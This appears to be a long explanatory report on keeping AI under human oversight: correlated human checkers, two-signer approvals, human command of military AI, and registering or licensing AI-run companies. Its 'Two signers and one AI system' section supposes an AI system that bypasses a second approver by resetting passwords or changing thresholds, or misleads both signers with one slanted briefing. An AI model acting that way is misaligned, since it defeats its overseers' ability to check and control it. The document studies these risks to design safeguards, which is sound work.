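Suppose that each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors get past both, and a third checker would reduce this to 0.8%. But if both checkers trust the same faulty summary, they may miss exactly the same errors. Then 20% get through, however many people sign. The general formula for two checkers is

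m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the share of errors that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's. When it is 1, both miss the same errors. With m at 20%, a ρ of 0.5 lets 12% through.

Checkers who never speak to each other may still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half of all errors are obvious enough that both checkers always catch them, and each checker independently misses 40% of the rest, each misses 20% overall. But 8% of errors get past both, twice the 4% we would get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

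People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check. If each checker then misses 45% of errors instead of 20%, two independent checks let through about 20% of errors, as many as one careful person would.

### How three people approved Citibank's mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent almost $900 million of its own money, repaying principal that was not due for years. Judge Jesse Furman explained how this happened in the trial court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

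Some lenders were leaving the loan that day. The easiest way to handle this in the bank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The user had to enter the internal account in three fields, "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND". The contractor who set up the payment filled in only "PRINCIPAL". A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough, although this contradicted the software's manual.

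Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning did not seem odd, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank and the warning did not show the amount. The contractor who had entered the payment found the mistake in a routine review the next day. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Law360 reported deals between the bank and lenders that December.

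Citibank had followed its own rule, and the software had enforced it. But the approvals gave little protection because everyone misread the same screen in the same way. In a paper on medication safety, Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. None of the approvers compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million that the lenders were supposed to get. If the screen had shown the total, a clerk who knew nothing about Flexcube could have spotted the difference.

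### How four crews missed six warheads

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. A squadron at Minot decided to send a different set of missiles for one of the pylons but did not update the documents that crews used each day. Those documents still listed the original set, whose warheads had not been removed.

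Four groups should have verified the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed them, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None did so properly. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that the navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which had no warheads. For more than 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing, as Senator Carl Levin complained in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008). A crew at Barksdale found them by following the normal procedure.

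If four crews each missed 20% of errors independently, about one error in 600 would get past all four. But these crews probably all believed the missiles were harmless, so they all had the same reason to skip the check.

The checks had also been getting weaker for years. Crews were supposed to verify the weapons in storage before starting any other work, which should have taken about 45 minutes, but they had begun hitching up the trailer during the check to save time. Signs and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. Some staff did not think that "verify" meant they had to look at the missile. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to confirm serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of long-range missiles. Inspectors had not caught these changes.

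The board recommended bringing back the signed handovers. Someone who has to match a serial number must look at the weapon, unless the number is copied from a list. But the B-52 could take off even if nobody had done any of the checks, whereas a missile crew cannot launch without the second key.

### What happens when nurses double-check medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses gave medicines in simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%.

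This is an improvement, but independent checkers would have done better. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two nurses whose misses were unrelated would have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, so they achieved about half the expected gain. In the formula above, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5, although some of the shortfall may come from nurses taking less care in pairs.

The average combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the less experienced nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared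 task. Independent double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Whether a second check catches a mistake also depends on the type of error. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. When the vial held the wrong drug, every pair told to double-check noticed, compared with 54% of the single-check group. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed, compared with 9% of the single-check group. A nurse can find a wrong vial by comparing the label with the order, but a wrong dose may match the order, so someone has to question the order itself.

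On real wards, nurses rarely check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses did them only about 1% of the time. In 93% of cases, they shared information as they checked, and the required checks were not associated with fewer errors. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those they did not. Nurses may have asked for a second opinion when they were unsure, which would be a good use of it.

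Westbrook is campaigning to end compulsory double-checking and points to a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped it for high-risk medicines. Researchers who monitored 4,417 children there over 40 months found no increase in errors or deaths. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether the practice reduces errors. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without, but whose authors doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

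Nurses often have good reasons to cut a check short. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, a belief that the risk is low and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A company that required two signatures on every large order would probably have the same problems, and a manager on a deadline would look for a colleague who signs quickly.

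### Two signers and one AI system

An AI-staffed organization could easily copy the technical block by having its software refuse to release a payment until two people approve it from separate accounts. But AI systems might also administer those accounts. If the system that proposes a payment can reset passwords, add users or change the approval threshold, it can bypass the second approver. That system must therefore be unable to change the block, and no AI system should have access to both approvers' credentials, much as no missile crew has all the codes.

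The two signers also need separate incentives. If both executives earn a bonus when a deal closes, neither gains much by finding a problem with it. The second signer could instead come from a risk department whose pay does not depend on the deal. That signer could also report to someone other than the executive who proposed the deal, so that the executive cannot replace a signer who refuses too often.

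Giving the two approvers separate sources of information is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a firm requires two executives to approve any contract worth over $10 million, and one AI system writes a briefing for both. If the briefing omits a large penalty clause, both will miss it unless one of them reads the contract. This is true even if they work in different departments and neither can sign for the other. A system trying to mislead both executives would need to write only one misleading document.

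Adding a signer does little when the signers know almost nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, if each has a 5% chance of being informed, the chance that at least one of them is informed is

1 − (1 − 0.05)² = 9.75%.

Even that assumes they learn about the contract independently. If they share a briefing, the chance could stay close to 5%, and the AI system would have nearly as much real authority as with one signer.

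The firm could instead give one executive the briefing and the other the contract, perhaps with help from another developer's AI system. Each would write down the price, the length of the contract and the largest penalty before seeing the other's answers. The software would block the signing until the answers matched. This would reveal the missing clause even if neither executive suspected anything, provided the second one read the contract or had a reliable system to read it. It would not help if the contract was accurate but the deal was foolish, since both executives would write down the same terms.

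The firm could also measure how independent its signers are by planting 100 errors in practice briefings. Suppose each signer misses 20. If they have only 4 of those misses in common, the second signer catches 16 errors that the first missed. If they have 16 in common, the second signer catches only 4, and the firm would probably gain more by giving that person different evidence than by hiring a third signer to read the same briefing.

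## Can military command be kept in human hands?

Two missile officers with separate keys carry out a launch order, but someone else decides to give it. The authority to make that decision is part of what armed forces call command. Commanders choose objectives, assign people and weapons to them, and set limits on what those forces may attack. AI systems already do some of the staff work behind these choices, and some weapons can pick their own targets.

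### Why command belongs to people

Military discipline depends on lawful orders. A soldier can go to prison for disobeying one or for obeying an obviously criminal order. Each order must therefore come from someone with the legal authority to give it, and software holds no rank. Soldiers can also refuse to act against their own public, whereas software has no duty to refuse.

The law of war also assumes that commanders are human. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a militia qualifies as a lawful fighting force only if its commander is "a person responsible for his subordinates". The treaty that created the International Criminal Court makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps against them. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its Supreme Court upheld a similar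 principle in 1946, in the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita.

The third reason is civilian control. The US Constitution makes an elected president commander in chief and lets Congress declare war. If AI systems chose the objectives and generals passed them on, the formal chain of command would stay the same, but elected officials would control less of what the forces did.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

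The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The phrase dates from 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centerpiece of the US position at the United Nations.

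The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human to approve each attack. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. They must verify, among other things, that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator. Lawyers must review it, and tests must include an enemy's likely countermeasures.

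Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not a model of tank. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

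The directive therefore reserves for humans the decision to build and field a kind of weapon, much as a bank might have people set a credit cutoff and automate the refusals. It excludes cyber operations and any system that is not a weapon, so a program that only recommends targets might fall outside it, even if officers accept nearly everything it recommends. The directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. And because it is a department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions.

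### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep military command in human hands concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. Their statement is not a treaty and has no system of inspection. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, passed the next month, made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty for ignoring that policy.

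Both texts reserve the final decision for humans but allow AI to help prepare it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less from a submarine near the coast, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide after a warning. Almost everything the president learned in those minutes would come from sensors and the software that interprets their data.

A human can still make a difference. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. That expectation gave him a reason to doubt the system that was independent of it. A president who sees only an AI system's assessment may have no independent reason to doubt it.

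### What Geneva left undecided

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. After years of discussion, countries meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They met under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those countries can block an agreement.

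Countries have not settled whether an international instrument on AI weapons will bind anyone, what it will forbid, or how much human control it will require. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened overnight. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief was more positive and called the result a "significant achievement", but it does not commit any country to keeping a human in command.

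Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing for many more of these weapons. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The department has proposed $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

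A human will hold the top post, so it is a reserved office in practice. How much that person controls will depend on how many machines each officer below has to supervise. In the same speech, Hegseth promised to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%, which could leave each remaining one with more to oversee.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to reserve decisions for humans through its contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the weapons use mainly because it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" so that the United States could keep pace with countries such as China, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Officials also argued that a private company should not decide how the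 armed forces operate within the law.

Both sides had a point. A military can't easily ask a toolmaker for permission in the middle of a war, and Anthropic is not elected. But "all lawful purposes" covers a lot, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive. The contract would have set a limit that the department could not lift by itself.

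The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the penalties in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of the break. Whatever the courts decide, a supplier's refusal has limited effect while the customer can turn to a rival.

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects instead that Anthropic's line, while perhaps ethically valuable, suggests that having a human authorize the attack is the central safeguard. The person who approves an attack by a permitted weapon could know almost nothing about the target.

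### Twenty seconds for each target

Lavender, an Israeli system, is the best-known example of that danger. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. After a check of several hundred names found the system right about 90% of the time, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying evidence, and they often checked little more than whether the target was a man.

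One user quoted by Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." He felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Whether analysts did those checks matters more than whether Lavender is called a database. People can skip required checks under pressure, as the crews at Minot did with their warheads, so the officers' account could be true even if the army described its rules accurately.

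Enemy speed doesn't explain why officers spent twenty seconds reviewing each target, though defenders of automation often cite the speed of modern war. Officers could have investigated beforehand whether a suspect belonged to an armed group, since that usually doesn't change within minutes the way his location can. Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. Reviewing them would take 200 hours at twenty seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take 6,000 hours, or about a month for 25 officers working eight hours a day. If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, it included about 3,700 mistakes.

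### Is the human approver an illusion?

Hill and Gerras think that human approval will fail in any intense war fought with AI. Sensors and autonomous weapons speed up the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, but people think no faster, so decisions pile up. Officers cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them unread, or changing the software's settings so that fewer cases reach them. The forces still claim to have a human in the loop, even though the software is making the decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that military AI able to kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable".

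Until recently armed forces had little choice but to keep people involved, because AI could suggest targets but not carry out an attack. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that technology can now complete every step of an attack. Its example comes from cyber defense, where an attacker's AI might exploit a flaw in minutes while the repair waits for a human reviewer. This is a good case for automating repairs but a weaker one for automating killing, since people can usually undo a bad software patch.

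According to *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued in a 2026 essay that the debate over humans in the loop is a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between what people mean and what AI systems calculate. Suppose officers ask a system to delay enemy supplies, and it recommends bombing a bridge at eight in the morning. It may have picked that time because wrecked commuter traffic would block the road for longest. An officer who sees only the bridge and a high score could study the screen for an hour without learning this. More time helps with the problem Hill and Gerras describe, but solving Maoz's requires knowing why the system chose the target.

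The same response to Maoz discusses an American strike on a school during the 2026 campaign against Iran. A preliminary military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, although public satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. US forces used AI to process intelligence in the campaign, but that does not establish that AI chose the school, and old data could also have misled a purely human staff. An approver would probably not have stopped the strike after rereading the target file, but might have after seeing a recent image.

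Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in that war. The claim is plausible for planned strikes, where staff have hours or days to decide, but it applies less clearly to defending against a swarm of incoming drones.

### Deciding in advance

Before the fighting speeds up, people can choose the targets, the area, the hours and the rules of engagement (the conditions under which forces may fire). A missile flying at 700 meters a second, first seen 25 kilometers away, reaches a ship in about 36 seconds. If twenty arrive together, a human approver has less than two seconds for each. The captain can still decide when to switch the ship's guns to automatic and what they may fire at.

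In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen. The British inquiry blamed several things, including criteria for classifying missiles that were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Leaving the decision to fire with humans did not prevent the deaths, but narrower criteria set weeks earlier might have.

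How much an advance decision controls depends on how narrow it is. Suppose that c civilian vehicles enter an area each hour, and a weapon mistakes each one for a target with probability q. Over T hours, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

c × T × q.

With 40 vehicles an hour and a 0.1% chance (q) of mistakenly attacking each one, a one-hour authorization leads to 0.04 mistaken attacks on average, and a week-long authorization leads to almost seven. The commander signs one order in either case, but with the week-long authorization nobody can say that the commander chose what the weapon hit.

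Jamming can also make last-minute human approval impossible by cutting the radio link to a drone. A drone that had to wait for permission to strike would then be useless. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine has used loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage. These are drones that circle before diving on a target. An operator can still choose the target, or at least the stretch of front, before launch.

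The time available is therefore a reasonable guide to which decisions humans can keep, as these rough estimates suggest.

| Decision | Time available | What a human can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Going to war, or setting rules of engagement | Days or more | The decision itself |
| Using nuclear weapons | Minutes at worst | The decision itself, though with little time to test a warning |
| Striking a building or a named person | Usually hours or days | Each strike, using evidence from outside the targeting system |
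| Attacking a moving unit | Minutes | The particular unit, the area and a time limit |
| Stopping incoming missiles or drones | Seconds | When automatic fire is on, and against what |

Enemy speed justifies automation only in the last row of the table, and sometimes in the row above it. A military that required human approval for every interception would lose ships. If it spent ten minutes checking each name on a target list, it would strike fewer people each day, and some of those it missed would be real militants who went on fighting. That is a serious drawback, but commanders can choose to accept it.

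Time limits on weapons authorizations need a default because overloaded staff will miss some reviews. If authorizations expire automatically, some weapons will sit idle, and if they renew automatically, some will be left running. Retaliation can also be kept separate from defense. A ship may shoot down a missile automatically but wait for a human to decide whether to fire on the launcher. The launcher might drive away in the meantime, but the crew would have time to find out whose it was.

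## How could companies run mainly by AI be registered or licensed?

Governments generally do not know which companies are run mainly by AI, because no law requires companies to tell them. Registration would give officials a list of such companies. Under licensing, a company would also need permission before it started operating and would have to keep meeting conditions afterwards. Two bills in Argentina would require AI-run companies to register, but not to get a license.

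### The automated company in the government's bill

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace a 1972 company law. The May 28 draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, provides for two kinds of company that software could run.

Article 14 covers the simpler one, the automated company, which can be a company of any type that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human workers for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its founding document and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable, with its assets, for harm that its AI causes. Companies are already liable in this way for most of what they do, so the rule mainly stops a company from arguing that the AI acted on its own. Article 14 sets no minimum for those assets and does not require insurance.

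An automated company may have no staff, but Article 88 still requires one or more human or legal persons to administer it. If the administrator is a legal person, Article 92 requires it to name a single human to do the job. Article 102 allows administrators to use AI, even to make decisions, but they must configure and supervise it, and they remain liable. An automated company would therefore comply with the American bills that would bar AI from company office.

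Article 101 makes the administrators liable only for harm they cause through fault or intent. If they set up the AI carefully and it still ruins a supplier, the supplier can recover only from the company's assets.

### Does the blockchain company need a human in charge?

The second kind is a DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization. Its rules are programs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. The draft calls these programs the protocol. A DAO's members usually hold digital tokens that give them votes. Articles 258 to 265 would make the DAO a new type of company.

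Article 260 of the draft requires a DAO to have one or more humans as legal *representatives*, who bind it in acts "that require human intervention". This wording does not support press reports of companies with no human in charge, or legal commentary that says the article requires human administrators. A representative signs for the company, while an administrator decides what it does. The draft separates these roles in Article 257, which also applies to DAOs where it fits them and says that a representative does not have to belong to the body that administers the company.

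Article 88, the general rule on administrators, also applies to a DAO only as far as it fits. Since Article 258 allows a DAO to be wholly autonomous, with its protocol setting the rules for decisions, the most likely reading is that the protocol may run the company while a human signs. A judge could still decide that Article 88 fits well enough to require an administrator. The representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions, so a person who signs whatever the protocol decides is unlikely to be liable if doing so breaks no law.

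Argentina's draft law would not let AI agents own a company, although The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that they could. Article 1 defines a company as formed by one or more persons, and AI is not a person. Article 261 allows only members with previously verified identities to acquire a stake in a DAO. Article 92 also bars DAOs from administering other companies, which prevents a protocol from running an ordinary company through a human it chooses.

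Accounts also differ on the promoter, the person who sets up the DAO. Under Article 262, the promoter has unlimited liability for debts taken on to form and register the company. Once registered, the company takes over those debts if they were legitimately incurred, and creditors can no longer pursue the promoter for them. The promoter's liability therefore doesn't cover harm the DAO causes later. The promoter may not be human, because Article 261 defines the promoter only as the "person" who signs the founding document and takes charge of forming the DAO, and in company law a "person" usually includes a company.

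A DAO must register the address of its program and a hash of the code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. If the DAO replaces the program, it has 30 days to register the new one. This works well for a fixed set of voting rules. But if the program gets its decisions from an AI model on another company's servers, the model can change completely while the hash stays the same.

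### The rival bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, has introduced a bill that would add to the 1972 law instead of replacing it. The bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would require every automated company to have a compliance officer, a human living in Argentina who is responsible for the AI operating lawfully and for the company's tax, employment and consumer obligations.

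Article 21 has an unusual penalty for leaving this post empty. After 30 days without a replacement, administrators, and any owners who accepted or tolerated the vacancy, become personally liable for debts that arise during it. Suppose the officer leaves on March 1 and the company appoints another on May 1. If the company signs a contract on April 10 and can't pay, the supplier can pursue the houses of those owners. The wording seems to cover a contract signed on March 10 too, since that debt arose during the vacancy. The new appointment restores limited liability only for later debts.

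Enforcing the penalty doesn't require an inspector, because unpaid creditors have a strong incentive to check whether the post was empty. But the penalty doesn't stop a company from appointing a figurehead. Article 21 sets no qualifications for the officer and gives the officer no power to stop the AI.

| | Government bill: automated company | Government bill: DAO | SIMOSO: automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
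| Human required | An administrator, or the human acting for a company that holds the post | A legal representative | A compliance officer living in Argentina |
| Who pays for harm | The company, and administrators at fault | The company, and the representative in limited cases | The company, and the officer for unlawful operation |
| Insurance | Article 14 requires none | The DAO articles require none | Required above a size or risk that regulations will set |
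| Special records | None in Article 14 | Public digital records that show its finances | Records that let officials reconstruct important automated decisions |

SIMOSO also creates a voluntary register of critical AI systems. If a company lists its systems and keeps the entries up to date, the law presumes that its compliance officer took proper care, unless someone proves otherwise. This is an easy way to get information, but companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer it.

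Neither bill creates a license. SIMOSO states a principle of checking companies after they start rather than before, and gives officials 24 working hours to register a low-risk company. Article 2 of the government's draft forbids registries from adding their own conditions.

### The argument over "non-human" companies

Milei argues that the new category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate because officials would deal with a named structure rather than software that nobody answers for, according to The Next Web. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*.

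The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing the clearly accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the city of Batavia there, and ruled the region from it as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

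Suleyman's objection does not really apply to the draft, which gives legal standing to companies but not to the AI inside them. Harari's objection is stronger, especially for the DAO, whose only required human might just sign papers. It is weaker for the automated company, whose administrators must supervise its AI. Milei is right that a register helps regulators, but only if the companies they most need to know about join it.

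Sturzenegger's claim is hard to test, since no country has had such companies in large numbers. One reason to doubt it is that a thousand companies using the same AI model could all make the same mistake on the same day, while companies run by people tend to make different mistakes at different times.

The bill has moved slowly. Ybarra reported on June 24 that the committee debate would continue the following week, but the second hearing did not take place until August 11. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* records sharp disagreement at that hearing. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, said the bill served only to limit business owners' liability. The head of the agency that fights money laundering said it would keep and strengthen the existing controls. On August 19 the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation committee,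 which planned to hear more experts the next week, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Much of the resistance that day was unrelated to AI. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja provinces objected that the bill would take over provincial powers.

### What Wyoming and the Marshall Islands register

Since 2021, Wyoming has registered decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) as a kind of limited liability company. The company must state in its founding document that it is a DAO and show this in its name. It must also give the state a public identifier for the programs that run it, and keep a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. As first passed, the law let founders choose whether the members or an algorithm would manage the company. A DAO's programs must be updatable so that someone can correct a fault. A DAO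 that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year must dissolve.

A later Wyoming law, in force since 2024, covers nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. This minimum ensures that many people belong, but none of them has to take part in decisions.

The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state with a large business in registering foreign ships and companies, passed its own DAO law in 2022. The law also lets members or algorithms manage the company. A local registered agent handles the paperwork, and people with a large share of the voting rights must prove who they are.

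DAO members had a good reason to register under these laws. If they had no registered company, a court might treat them as partners and make each of them liable for all the group's debts. An ordinary AI-run firm has no such reason, because it can already form a normal company with limited liability.

The laws also fail to distinguish companies run by AI from those run by people. They cover a DAO whose human members vote on everything, but not a purchasing firm that AI runs through an ordinary bank account. Wyoming's one-year inactivity rule would not remove software that nobody owns but that keeps trading, such as Fagan's abandoned newsletter.

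### A-corps and holding companies

The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a company form for AI agents called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI would run and humans would own. Without it, someone defrauded by an AI agent has to identify which agent did it, which is hard because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge or disappear in the middle of a task. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. If one of its 500 copies of an agent sent a fraudulent invoice, the A-corp would pay, and the victim would not need to work out which copy sent it.

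An A-corp would link each action to human owners, whom a court can find. It is also meant to sort AI agents into stable groups. An AI that runs an A-corp would lose money if another agent misused the company's accounts, so it has a reason to share access only with agents that share its goals. Officials could then tell which agents act together by which company they belong to, without having to inspect the agents.

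A good register is enough to link actions to owners, but the sorting depends on AI systems that aim to keep the company's money and can judge one another's goals. Nobody knows whether future systems will do either. The design also works only if agents can't trade outside an A-corp. To prevent that, a government could give each A-corp a digital signature and tell banks and payment firms to refuse agents without one, much as they now refuse customers who won't prove their identity.

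Another design puts AI and humans in separate companies. AI runs an operating company, and a holding company with a human board owns all its shares. The holding company reserves decisions such as borrowing, entering a new business, replacing the AI model or putting in more money. If it gives the operating company $2 million, the AI can spend that without asking, but it has to go back to the board for more, and the board can then look at what the first $2 million bought. Business groups already work this way, so lawyers would know how to write the documents.

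The same structure could leave victims unpaid. A parent company is not usually liable for a subsidiary's debts, so if the operating company causes $50 million of harm, the victims may get only what remains of the $2 million. Missouri's bill would let courts hold the parent liable if it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary, but compulsory insurance would be a simpler remedy. The humans could also take on more companies than they can properly oversee. If one board oversees 100 operating companies and meets for eight hours a month, it has less than five minutes a month for each.

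### What a license could require

A register records what a company declares. Airlines and banks must show a regulator that they are competent before they open, and the regulator must approve the people in charge as well as the business.

A large American airline must have a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. The director of operations must hold the highest grade of pilot's license and normally needs at least three years' recent experience managing flight operations. If one of these people leaves, the airline has ten days to tell the Federal Aviation Administration. Before a new airline can sell tickets, it must make test flights with inspectors watching, and a separate department examines its finances, its managers and their record of obeying the law.

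In the United Kingdom, a bank's senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start work. They must be "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and personal finances. Each has a written statement of the parts of the bank they are responsible for, so that it is clear who was accountable if something fails. A new bank may spend up to a year under restrictions, often with its total deposits limited to £50,000, while it finishes hiring staff and testing its systems.

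A license for AI-run companies could require an entry test. The company might trade for six months under a low spending limit, while the regulator sent it false invoices and requests to break the law to see which ones the AI rejected or passed to a human. The regulator could also order a shutdown without warning and time how long the responsible manager took to carry it out. A manager who did not know how to stop the system would fail, even if the company's paperwork was good.

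In a fit-and-proper review, the regulator would check whether the manager understood the business and had enough time for it. Arizona limits each compliance lawyer to three firms, and a similar limit could apply to managers. These measures would raise what Aghion and Tirole call E, the chance that the superior is informed, which neither Argentine bill is designed to do.

For **inspection**, officials would need the company's records of automated decisions and a way to question the AI itself. The Argentine government's draft would make this difficult for DAOs, because officials would need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets. A licensing law could make access a condition of the license. The law would also need a rule for new models. An airline needs approval before it flies a new type of aircraft, but companies may replace their AI several times a year, so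 the regulator might instead approve a standard test that each new model had to pass.

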